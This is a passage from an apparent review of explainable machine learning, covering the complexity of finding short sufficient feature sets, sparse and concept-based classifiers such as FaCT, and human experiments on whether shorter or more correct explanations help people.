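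| Function | Input | Guarantee | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 20 features | at least one 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND of 20 features | all 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Majority of 101 features | any | 51 | 21 |
| Parity of 20 features | any | 20 | 20 |

If a classifier computes the AND of 20 binary features, any one feature that is 0 is enough to guarantee an output of 0. If the output only has to be 0 for 99% of inputs, no features are needed, because only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs gives a 1. Guaranteeing an output of 1 takes all 20 features, because any feature left free could be 0. Parity, which is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, needs every feature for every input, because changing any one of them changes the output.

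Accepting a 1% error helps a lot with the majority vote but not at all with parity. With 19 features fixed, the last one still decides the output, so the probability that the prediction stays the same is 50%. Izza and colleagues also found this pattern with random forests. Across their 17 datasets, the relaxation helped least on an artificial parity problem, where it reduced the number of features from 6.8 to 6.4.

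Average certificate complexity can be far below the worst case. Almost every input to the 20-feature AND contains a 0, so the average over all possible inputs is about 1.00002, although the only input with an output of 1 needs all 20 features. Someone who tested an explanation method on random inputs would wrongly conclude that one feature is always enough.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

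Even when a short certificate exists, finding it can be infeasible. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that when classifiers are arbitrary logic circuits, finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is hard for the complexity class NP^PP. Roughly, problems in this class involve guessing a candidate and then counting the cases in which it works, and both steps may be intractable. The paper also shows that the problem is easier for particular kinds of model. For decision trees, the deletion algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it remains manageable as the trees grow.

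Finding a sufficient set that is close to the smallest is also hard in general. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above zero. With 1,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 500.

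Blanc and colleagues nevertheless found an efficient algorithm with a guarantee. Let C(f) be the average certificate complexity, and choose an error ε and a failure rate δ. They prove that for at least a share 1 − δ of all inputs, the algorithm returns a set that

- keeps the prediction for at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs that agree with it, and
- has a size that is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ.

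The running time is polynomial in the same quantities and in d. The bound on the size doesn't include d, so adding thousands of irrelevant features wouldn't increase it.

The theorem is compatible with the hardness results because it guarantees less. It allows the algorithm to fail on a share δ of inputs, which can include all the hard ones. It also bounds the size of the algorithm's sets relative to the classifier's average certificate size, not the smallest certificate for the given input. If one input has a certificate of two features but the average is 51, the theorem doesn't guarantee a set of close to two features for that input.

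The proof also assumes yes/no features and gives all inputs equal weight, so for images the result again applies mostly to static. The algorithm must be able to run the classifier on any input. Apart from constants, the polynomial size bound in the proof grows with C(f)⁶ and with at least (1/εδ)²⁷, and the last factor alone is 10^54 when ε and δ are both 10%. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect short explanations when the average certificate is short, but it can't guarantee that five features will be enough.

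The algorithm measures how often the output changes when each feature has a small chance of being redrawn at random. It then fixes the feature that would make the output most stable, and repeats this for the remaining features.

Measuring stability helps when fixing any single feature doesn't change the probability of the prediction. Suppose the output is the parity of two features out of 1,000. Fixing either one leaves the probability of the prediction at 50%, so a search that uses only that probability, as Anchors does, can't distinguish them from the other 998. But if each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn, the output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing one of the two relevant features reduces this to 5%, while fixing any other feature doesn't change it.

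### When one masked run is a proof

Sufficiency is much easier to prove for monotone functions, for which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose the output is 1. If any setting of the features outside S changes it to 0, setting them all to 0 does too, so a single run with them all at 0 proves that S is sufficient if the output stays 1. The five-feature classifier used earlier, (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4), is monotone, which is why masking with zeros gave the right answer there. The loan tree isn't, because switching from a car loan to a mortgage can help one applicant and hurt another.

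For monotone functions, the deletion algorithm thus needs only one run of the classifier per feature. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm whose number of runs grows with k⁸ log d, where d is the number of features and k is the largest certificate size that any input requires. This grows more slowly with d, but k⁸ is already 390,625 for k = 5, so testing the features one by one takes fewer runs unless there are millions of them.

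They also proved that if the function can be anything, the number of runs must grow at least as fast as 2^k, which is 32 for k = 5 and about a trillion for k = 40. So without knowledge of the model's structure, it is practical to find short certificates if every input has one, but not to find long ones.

### What the complexity-gap theorem limits

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs, which seems to rule out short explanations. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The core of the proof is that if a simpler function g agreed with the model f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would be just as simple.

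In this theorem, an explanation is a function that replaces the whole model. The theorem applies to the claim that a small decision tree always agrees with the neural network it replaces. It would hold even if the two disagreed on only one input.

A sufficient set for one prediction makes a much narrower claim, which is that the model gives the same output for all inputs that share certain features. Take the classifier

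f(x) = x1 OR h(x2, ..., xd),

where h is as complicated as we like. No simple program computes f, yet for half of all possible inputs the one-feature explanation "x1 is 1" comes with a full guarantee. Parity is the opposite case. A program of one line computes it, but every prediction depends on every feature. The complexity of a model therefore doesn't determine how many features explain one of its predictions.

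For some functions, both kinds of explanation fail. Suppose a coin toss decides the label of each possible input with 20 binary features. An explanation can leave four given features free only if all 16 inputs that differ just in those features have the same label, and the chance of that is 1 in 32,768. There are 4,845 ways to choose the four features, so most inputs have no such set, and their shortest explanation typically contains 17 of the 20 features. Useful classifiers are not random in this way, since they could not learn anything from data if they were.

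Rao also argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones while staying accurate in the region they cover. The paper makes a broader claim about regulation, that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. If "explanation" means a substitute for the whole model, this follows from the theorem for models too complex for people to interpret. But under the credit rules described earlier, lenders have to give the principal reasons for one refusal, and the theorem doesn't show that such reasons must be long or wrong.

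## Building classifiers that decide from a few features or concepts

If a classifier uses hundreds of features for a prediction, no search method can find an accurate short explanation. A developer can train the classifier to use fewer features, or choose units larger than words and pixels. Either approach can make a short explanation accurate, although larger units may be harder to understand.

### Replacing the final layer

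Most image and text classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called deep features, and the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. In ResNet-50, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has a weight for each of 2,048 deep features. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the earlier layers and replaced the final one with a sparse layer, in which most weights are zero.

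They used the elastic net, which combines the penalties of Lasso and ridge regression. For a single numerical output y, it finds the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β − β₀)² + λ [α Σ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σ βⱼ²],

where N is the number of training examples and xᵢ holds the deep features of example i. The strength of the penalty is λ, and α divides it between the two parts. Adding the squares makes the choice between similar features less arbitrary than it is with Lasso alone.

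If the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, a penalty with λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5 moves each least-squares weight 0.2 closer to zero, stopping at zero, and then divides the result by 1.2. Weights of 0.50, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.05 become 0.25, 0.10, 0 and 0. A larger λ would remove more features.

Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers, from completely dense to empty, and chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough. Classifiers of toxic comments needed fewer than ten.

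The first test of the layers used only the features with the largest weights, ten for the image tasks and five for the text tasks. The second used only the remaining features. The table gives the accuracy in each case.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top features | Dense: the rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top features | Sparse: the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
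| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| SST (film reviews) | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and ten features per class accounted for nearly all of the remaining accuracy. On film reviews, the dense layer did little better than guessing when using only its five most heavily weighted features, and lost almost no accuracy without them. A list of those five would have explained the dense classifier very poorly. Wong and colleagues compare such lists to the principal reasons lenders give for refusing credit.

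The sparse layers have low accuracy with "the rest" partly because the penalty sets most weights to zero, so removing the top features leaves little or nothing to add up. The dense layer still classified 81.2% of the Places-10 photographs correctly without its top ten features, which shows that the other deep features contain useful information. The new classifier therefore depends on the sparse layer's features, but the task can be done without them.

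A prediction can also depend on more than 20 features even when each class's score uses only 20. The network predicts the class with the highest score, so explaining why "quill" scored higher than one other class could take 40 features if the two classes share none. Explaining why it scored higher than all 999 other classes could take many more.

A sparse layer can still make mistakes easier to find. Wong and colleagues examined a comment classifier that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. They used LIME to find the words that activated each deep feature. Identity words made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against toxicity, so the retraining seemed to have reversed the bias. In three examples, adding "christianity" to a toxic comment changed the prediction to "non-toxic". Those comments originally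 scored 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and adding the word lowered their scores by 0.03 to 0.06.

### Training a network to explain itself

A sparse final layer limits how many deep features a prediction uses, but each feature may still depend on the whole input. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) trained a network to select a small part of its input. The network is an LSTM, which reads the record of a business process, such as a loan application, one event at a time and predicts the next step.

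Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The network reads the full record and predicts the next activity and its time. It also gives every entry in the record a value between 0 and 1, and entries with at least 0.5 form the explanation.
2. The training program keeps those entries, replaces the others with values drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and runs the network again.

The network learns by minimising

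prediction error + time error + λ × (faithfulness error) + ξ × (size of the explanation).

The faithfulness error is large if the second run gives a low probability to the activity the first run predicted. The size term is the sum of the values given to all the entries. Raising ξ favours shorter explanations, and raising λ favours ones that preserve the prediction.

Bassan and colleagues tested the network on four event logs from banking and IT support. Training it to explain itself did not reduce its accuracy, and sometimes improved it. Its explanations were sufficient more often than those from Anchors, and took much less time to produce. Anchors was used on a network without this training, so the comparison reflects both the new network and the new way of choosing features.

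This design reduces a problem with the keep test: ordinary classifiers weren't trained on masked inputs. But the training doesn't guarantee that every explanation is sufficient. The network may also learn to encode its prediction in the choice of entries, as probably happened when Carter and colleagues trained new networks on selected pixels. Random replacements make such a signal harder to detect if they look like real data, because the original entries are then hard to distinguish from the replacements in the second run.

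### Adding up concepts in FaCT

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) changed both the classifier and the unit of explanation by inserting a sparse autoencoder into an image network. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, such as wheels, fur and the colour yellow, and reconstructs the network's internal values from a few of them at a time. The later layers receive only this reconstruction, so the prediction depends on these patterns, which the paper calls concepts.

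The rest of the network uses B-cos layers, whose output is always a weighted sum of their input, with weights that depend on that input. This makes it possible to split each class score exactly:

class score = sum of the contributions of all the concepts.

The dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and a setting limits how many can be active at each position in the image. For the last block of ResNet-50, the limit is 16. On a 7 × 7 grid, that allows up to 784 different concepts per image, or fewer if positions share concepts.

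Allowing more active concepts improved accuracy, and earlier layers needed more of them to reach the same accuracy. The chosen versions lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet compared with the same B-cos networks without the autoencoder. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found that covering 80% of the positive contributions to a class score took far fewer concepts than were active in the image.

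Covering 80% of the positive contributions doesn't test whether those concepts are sufficient for the prediction, because it ignores concepts that count against the class and the scores of other classes. Even when the contributions add up exactly to the score, they don't show what would happen if a concept were missing, because the weights depend on which concepts are present. As a simplified example, suppose a score is the product of two activations, 2 and 3. Two contributions of 3 add up exactly to the score of 6, but removing either concept reduces the score to 0 rather than 3.

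The researchers therefore also removed concepts in order of their contributions. The class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by other measures of importance. In the earlier layers, removing just a few concepts made accuracy drop very sharply. Those concepts were active in every image, and the researchers think they represent an average that the autoencoder always needs. Such concepts can affect the calculation a great deal, but a user can't learn anything about a particular photograph from them. When the researchers left them in place, the contributions still ranked the remaining concepts better than the other measures did.

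### Sufficient sets of named concepts

The concepts in FaCT have no names until someone looks at examples. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) started with concepts already named in words and searched for minimal sets of them that are sufficient or necessary for a prediction.

The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. Averaging the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a forest" gives a direction for "forest". To explain another classifier's prediction, the method translates the classifier's internal representation of the image into CLIP's space, erases some concepts, translates the result back and applies the classifier's final layer. A set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the method erases every other concept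 in the vocabulary. Concepts can be positive or negative, depending on whether the image's vector points towards or away from them.

The researchers tested three networks:

| Network | Images | Concepts in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | RIVAL10 and EuroSAT | 150 |
| ResNet18 | RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, separately trained | 300 |
| VGG19 | RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, separately trained | 200 |

RIVAL10 contains ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten types of land. The researchers grouped images into what they call behaviours, such as cars classified correctly or lakes mistaken for pasture, and explained up to 700 images per behaviour.

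Proving that a set of concepts is sufficient would require testing every combination of the others. To avoid this, the method assumes that the classifier is monotonic (restoring a concept never undoes the prediction), so one run with all the other concepts erased is enough. Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to images reduced to a common sufficient set. The prediction stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of the checks, depending on the behaviour. For rivers mistaken for annual crops, it changed almost half the time. They call these sets abductive explanations, but the sets lack the strict guarantee that abductive explanations have when they are built from raw inputs.

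For minimal necessary sets, the researchers prove that the one-run definition is correct without the assumption. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is itself a smaller necessary set. But two of the three search methods shorten sets by removing one concept at a time, so they can miss smaller sets if the classifier isn't monotonic.

An image often had hundreds of explanations. In the longest search with one erasure method, correctly classified cars averaged 548 sufficient sets, and lakes mistaken for pasture averaged more than 10,000. Even so, for each of the four behaviours in the main comparison, there was at least one erasure method with which no more than five explanations were needed for every image to have at least one of them. With the next best methods, at most ten were needed. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets did.

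### How much depends on the vocabulary and the erasure method

Part of this result comes from the search. One search method tests every explanation found for any image on all the other images in the group, which raises coverage by design. Having hundreds of explanations per image also makes it easier to find one that many images share. The best coverage sometimes came from necessary sets, so it isn't always evidence that a few concepts are sufficient.

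Another advantage of short sets is that two images are more likely to share one, because there are fewer possible short sets. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 300 single concepts, 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. One of the search methods also stopped at two concepts. The researchers conclude that searching for long explanations is unnecessary, but even if each long set covers few images, some images may not have a short one.

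The erasure method matters even more. The table lists the most common explanations for ResNet18's correct "car" predictions, with the share of images each one covers.

| Erasure method | Sufficient set | Images | Necessary set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | flight (negative) | 88% | six concepts | 19% |
| SpLiCE | wagon, continental, golf, civic | 17% | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | none found | – | wheel, barrier (negative) | 89% |

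For the same classifier, one concept is enough for most cars with Ortho, while the best sufficient set with SpLiCE has four concepts and covers only a sixth of the images.

The difference probably comes from what each method leaves behind. Ortho changes the image's vector as little as possible while setting the strength of each erased concept to zero. If z is the original vector, C the matrix of concept vectors and t the list of target strengths, the new vector is

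r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. Anything in z that the vocabulary can't express stays in place. CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions here, so 300 concepts leave at least 212 dimensions untouched. A single concept may therefore be enough only in combination with this unnamed remainder. SpLiCE instead rebuilds the vector from the kept concepts alone, so they have to do more of the work. LEACE learns a transformation that stops linear classifiers from detecting the erased concepts. It was so slow that the search rarely found any sufficient sets before time ran out.

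The choice of vocabulary has a similar influence. The researchers started with about 13,000 common words from photo captions, removed near-duplicates and words very close to the class names, and kept the 150 to 300 words with the strongest average activation. They also left out images that even the full vocabulary could not explain, so "all images" means only those it could explain. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing 150 concepts was enough to change the prediction for at least 75% of images. It took 650 concepts to reach 75% when the words were chosen by how common they were.

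Some of the explanations make little sense. For ResNet18, "plate" alone was sufficient for 99% of the correctly classified satellite images of annual crops. For VGG19, "modest" was sufficient for 96% and "jacket" for 88%. These words may stand for visual patterns that have no better name in the vocabulary, or reflect errors in the translation to CLIP's space. The translation was worst for VGG19. On one set of images, translating to CLIP's space and back raised the measured strength of "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33. High coverage shows that a direction in the representation matters for many images, but not that the word describes it correctly.

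### Does the complexity move into the features?

A common objection to sparse layers and concept models is that each of the few final features may summarise the whole image. In the extreme case, a developer could define a single feature as the network's own score for "ship". That feature alone would explain every decision about ships, but the explanation would be useless. Giving "taxi" as the reason for "car" has nearly the same problem.

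Parchami-Araghi and colleagues raise a version of this objection against earlier concept models, which base their decisions on concepts but detect those concepts with an uninterpretable network. Attempts to trace the concepts back to the image have suggested that they may not match what the explanation shows.

Wong and colleagues aim to help developers find unexpected behaviour, which is a more modest goal than describing the whole decision process. They use LIME and artificial images that strongly activate a deep feature to show what it responds to. A user who wants to understand 20 features therefore has to interpret 20 further explanations, which have the masking and fidelity problems described earlier.

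They also found that the artificial images made for ordinary networks were often hard to interpret. The examples in the main part of their paper therefore come from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, whose features tend to be easier for people to recognise. With a sparse layer, that network was 60.0% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary one. Its features were also less sufficient in this comparison. The top ten per class gave an accuracy of 45.8%, about three quarters of its total, while the ordinary network's top ten gave 97% of its total.

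FaCT answers the objection by tracing each concept back to the pixels. Because the earlier layers are also B-cos layers, a concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as easier to interpret than the network's original channels. Showing the pixel contributions raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may be regression to the mean, because the comparison focused on concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the pixel contributions.

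A pixel map shows where a concept is, but the user still has to work out what the concept means. The researchers used software to name the concepts in a photograph of a basketball game. The best of its top three suggestions was "rugby" for a concept the researchers described as a man in a sports shirt, and "flexible" for one that responded to limbs.

An experiment by Canizales and colleagues supports the objection more directly. Erasing the concepts in necessary sets, such as sea and freight for ships, from the internal representation had changed the prediction. When they used an image generator to remove the corresponding objects from the photographs instead, the networks still classified 96% of the images correctly, and the vectors still pointed towards the missing concepts.

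The researchers suggest that the networks infer the missing concepts from the rest of the scene. If so, "sea" in the representation would include evidence from the ship itself. Alternatively, the direction labelled "sea" may be a poor measure of whether an image contains sea. In either case, someone who took "sea and freight" to mean two things visible in the photograph would expect the prediction to change when both disappeared, but it usually does not.

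## Testing whether shorter explanations help people

Only experiments with people can settle whether a short list of features helps the person who reads it. "Helps" can mean that people prefer the explanation, predict the model's output more accurately, catch more of its mistakes, or make better decisions. Few experiments change only k, the number of features. Most change something related, such as the length of the text, how much of the system the explanation covers, or how accurate it is.

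### What people prefer

In the experiment on symptoms described earlier, people preferred one cause to three. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues argued in 2017 that this preference for simplicity may come from the artificial scenarios that psychologists use. According to *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, they instead gave participants real questions, such as why China's population was not shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. A simple answer might mention only the exemptions for rural areas and ethnic minorities, while a complex one added that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine.

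*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* reports that in natural settings like this one, people have found complex explanations more satisfying. Zemla and colleagues conclude that people add causes to make a public event seem inevitable. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests instead that people have learned that such events usually have several causes. These experiments varied the number of causes given for a public event, not the number of features in an explanation of a classifier, but they make it unsafe to assume that people always prefer the shortest list.

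Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did vary k, the number of concepts in an explanation. Each concept has a positive or negative weight. For example, one explanation of why a network labelled a photograph "bedroom" has 37 concepts, including "bed" (+4.2) and "coffee table" (−1.5). In their experiment, 125 online participants used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in each image when there were eight and 56.8% when there were 32.

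Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and the paper treats 32 as an upper bound. But the researchers chose to test only 8, 16 and 32 concepts, and people were much worse at using 32 than 8. Even with 8, they predicted the model's output correctly only 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead. Individual scores varied so widely that this difference means little.

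Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, kept the number of features in an explanation at five and changed which five it used. They first asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers who leave a telecoms company and one about the physical signs of smoking. They then chose features in two ways, either picking the five most informative or taking the eight or nine most informative and keeping the five that people understood best. For smoking, the second method replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight.

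When 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better, they picked the one with the more familiar features in 200 of 300 choices about smoking and 185 of 300 about telecoms customers. Another 59 people rated the explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. The average ratings differed by 0.1 and 1.0 points, and neither difference was significant. A direct choice can reveal a preference too small to show up in ratings. Neither test measured whether people had understood the explanations.

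Rossberg and colleagues report that choosing familiar features had almost no effect on accuracy, but they compared two five-feature models. A random forest averaged 83.1% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on smokers and non-smokers) with all 24 features, and about 75.5% with either set of five. The models had different settings, so the gap is only a rough estimate, but five features were probably too few to match the full model. On the telecoms data, five features did no worse than all 19.

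### Predicting what the model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments that vary k. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either all eight facts or only two (floor area and the number of bathrooms), and the screen either showed its coefficients or hid them. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, except for one of the unusual apartments at the end.

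In the first two experiments, with 1,250 and 750 people, participants guessed the model's prediction before they saw it. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, while those who saw all eight coefficients guessed less accurately than people who saw none.

This experiment is good evidence that people can use two features more easily than eight, but it didn't compare five with ten. The two-feature model also used no other features, so anyone who knew that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot had nearly everything needed to work out the price it predicted. A reader given only the five largest contributions from a 50-feature model can't do this, because they don't know what the other 45 add up to. The experiment therefore supports building small models more than it supports shortening the explanations of large ones.

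For text, the shortest selections did not help people. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models that pick out between 10% and 50% of a film review and classify the review from that part alone. They showed only the selected words to online workers, who guessed whether the review was positive or negative. Other workers saw the same amount of randomly selected text. In total, 110 people took part, and nobody saw the same review twice. The table gives the workers' F-scores on negative reviews.

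| Share of the review shown | Model's selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Across all reviews, workers who saw the 10% of the text that the model selected were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw a random 10%. That gap is too small to show that the model's selection was worse, but the selection gave people no advantage. The benefit of showing more text levelled off at about 40%. The reviews are long, so even the 10% selections probably contained dozens of words, far more than LIME's ten.

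The experiment varies k, but it measures something narrower than how well people understand the model. Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the models had classified correctly, so a worker could succeed by judging the review's sentiment without knowing how the model worked. They also trained a separate model for each length, so the 10% and 50% selections explain different models.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much effort longer explanations take. They wrote sets of rules that supposedly described how a machine recommends meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to work out whether it would still be right after a change in the alien's circumstances. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed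 the results of about 370 who passed the practice questions.

Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, but after correction for multiple tests, this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, and people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named the concepts than when the rules spelled them out each time. Replacing many simple features with a few named concepts may therefore make an explanation shorter but slower to use.

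Neither the length of the rules nor the number of concepts had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants could reread the rules and knew that accuracy mattered more than speed, so limited memory was less likely to cause mistakes. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some difficulties. The experiment also did not vary k, since every question involved three facts about the alien, whether the rules had two lines or ten.

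### Complete explanations and correct ones

An explanation can be short because it leaves things out or because it replaces the model with something simpler. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tried to separate the two in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. They call an explanation complete if it describes the whole system, and sound if everything in it is true. Seventeen people listened to songs chosen by a music recommender and read explanations of each choice on paper. The recommender combined 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound showed a much simpler tree with a single feature, such as loudness.

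People with the more complete explanations named more of the features the recommender used (5.5 on average, compared with 4.3) and fewer that it did not use (4.6, compared with 6.3). The group whose explanations were both complete and sound had three of the four best overall scores for understanding. Sound but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst scores. The group with one-feature explanations gave the three lowest ratings for trust, and one member complained that loudness had come up again.

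These results are only weak evidence against very short explanations. Each group had just four or five members. The complete explanations also included other kinds of information, such as a diagram of the whole process, and the one-feature explanations were inaccurate as well as short. The study therefore doesn't show what effect changing only k would have. Its results are consistent with the earlier study of structured attention graphs, in which people predicted a classifier's behavior better from several sufficient sets and their subsets than from one heatmap.

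Kulesza and colleagues also found that every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Someone who sees only five features has even less information to correct such a mistake.

If completeness helps, correctness should help too. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Participants saw a jagged curve of 200 points and had to predict which of two classes an AI would assign to it. The answer depended on whether a particular stretch of 30 points contained an added peak or an added valley, which was hard to distinguish from the curve's other bumps. A coloured highlight marked the stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered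 the right place. The highlight stayed the same size, so the experiment varied correctness but not k. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. They also described in words what they thought the AI based its predictions on.

| Correctness of the highlight | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
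|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a highlight that was 70% correct was nearly useless. The difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. An improvement in a fidelity score may therefore matter a lot to users at one point on the scale and not at all at another.

The result for the fully correct highlight is less encouraging for short explanations. It marked exactly the part of the curve that decided the class, yet many people predicted at about the level of chance, and fewer than a third could describe the pattern. The highlight showed people where to look without explaining what mattered there, and a list of five image segments has the same gap. People were also poor judges of whether they had understood. Their ratings of the explanations were related to how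 well they predicted only in the group with fully correct highlights.

### Catching the model's mistakes

The best-known evidence that a short explanation can expose a bad model comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it.

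| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and it is hard to see what else could have led so many more students to think of snow. Still, the same students answered both times, and no comparison group saw the photographs again without explanations. The test also didn't include a good model, so it can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. The flaw was unusually easy to display because one familiar thing, snow, accounted for the classifier's behaviour. The study did not vary k, and it can't show whether explanations help people find flaws that involve many features or an interaction between them.

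The apartment experiments included a mistake of that harder kind. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced far too high. In the first two experiments, seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting this mistake, as their estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who could not see them.

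Using two features instead of eight did not strongly affect whether people caught the mistake. The eight-feature model included the number of bedrooms, but its coefficients didn't show that the value of a third bathroom should depend on that number. A list of features and weights, whatever its length, doesn't show an interaction that the model has failed to learn.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible coefficients disappeared. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so it did not vary k. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients again did worse than those who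 didn't, but the difference was not significant among participants who saw the warning. So even two coefficients can draw attention away from the case, and one sentence about what was unusual helped participants more than showing them how the model worked.

### Making better decisions

Being able to predict a model's output is useful if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have made better estimates if they had accepted the model's prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the model more closely when it had two visible features than when it had eight hidden ones, but they found no significant difference in the first two experiments. In the first experiment, participants said they were slightly more confident in the model with two visible features, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

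The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more direct measure called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Suppose someone first guesses $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million. The weight is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway towards the prediction. The weight did not differ significantly between the two presentations either.

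Having a model at all did affect accuracy. In the first two experiments, people with any version of the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without it. They did worse than people without it on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. Among people who had the model, those who saw all eight coefficients made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. This pattern appeared in both experiments, though the researchers noticed it only afterward. Too long an explanation may therefore lead to worse decisions, even though the two-feature explanation was no better than no explanation.

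Ribeiro and colleagues report more positive results for a different task, choosing between two classifiers. The first was the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism described earlier, which relied partly on message headers. The researchers trained the second on posts from which they had removed many such clues. The first was more accurate on the original test data (94.0%, compared with 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of websites (57.3%, compared with 69.0%). Groups of 100 online workers each saw six words from each of six documents per classifier, and most workers correctly chose the second.

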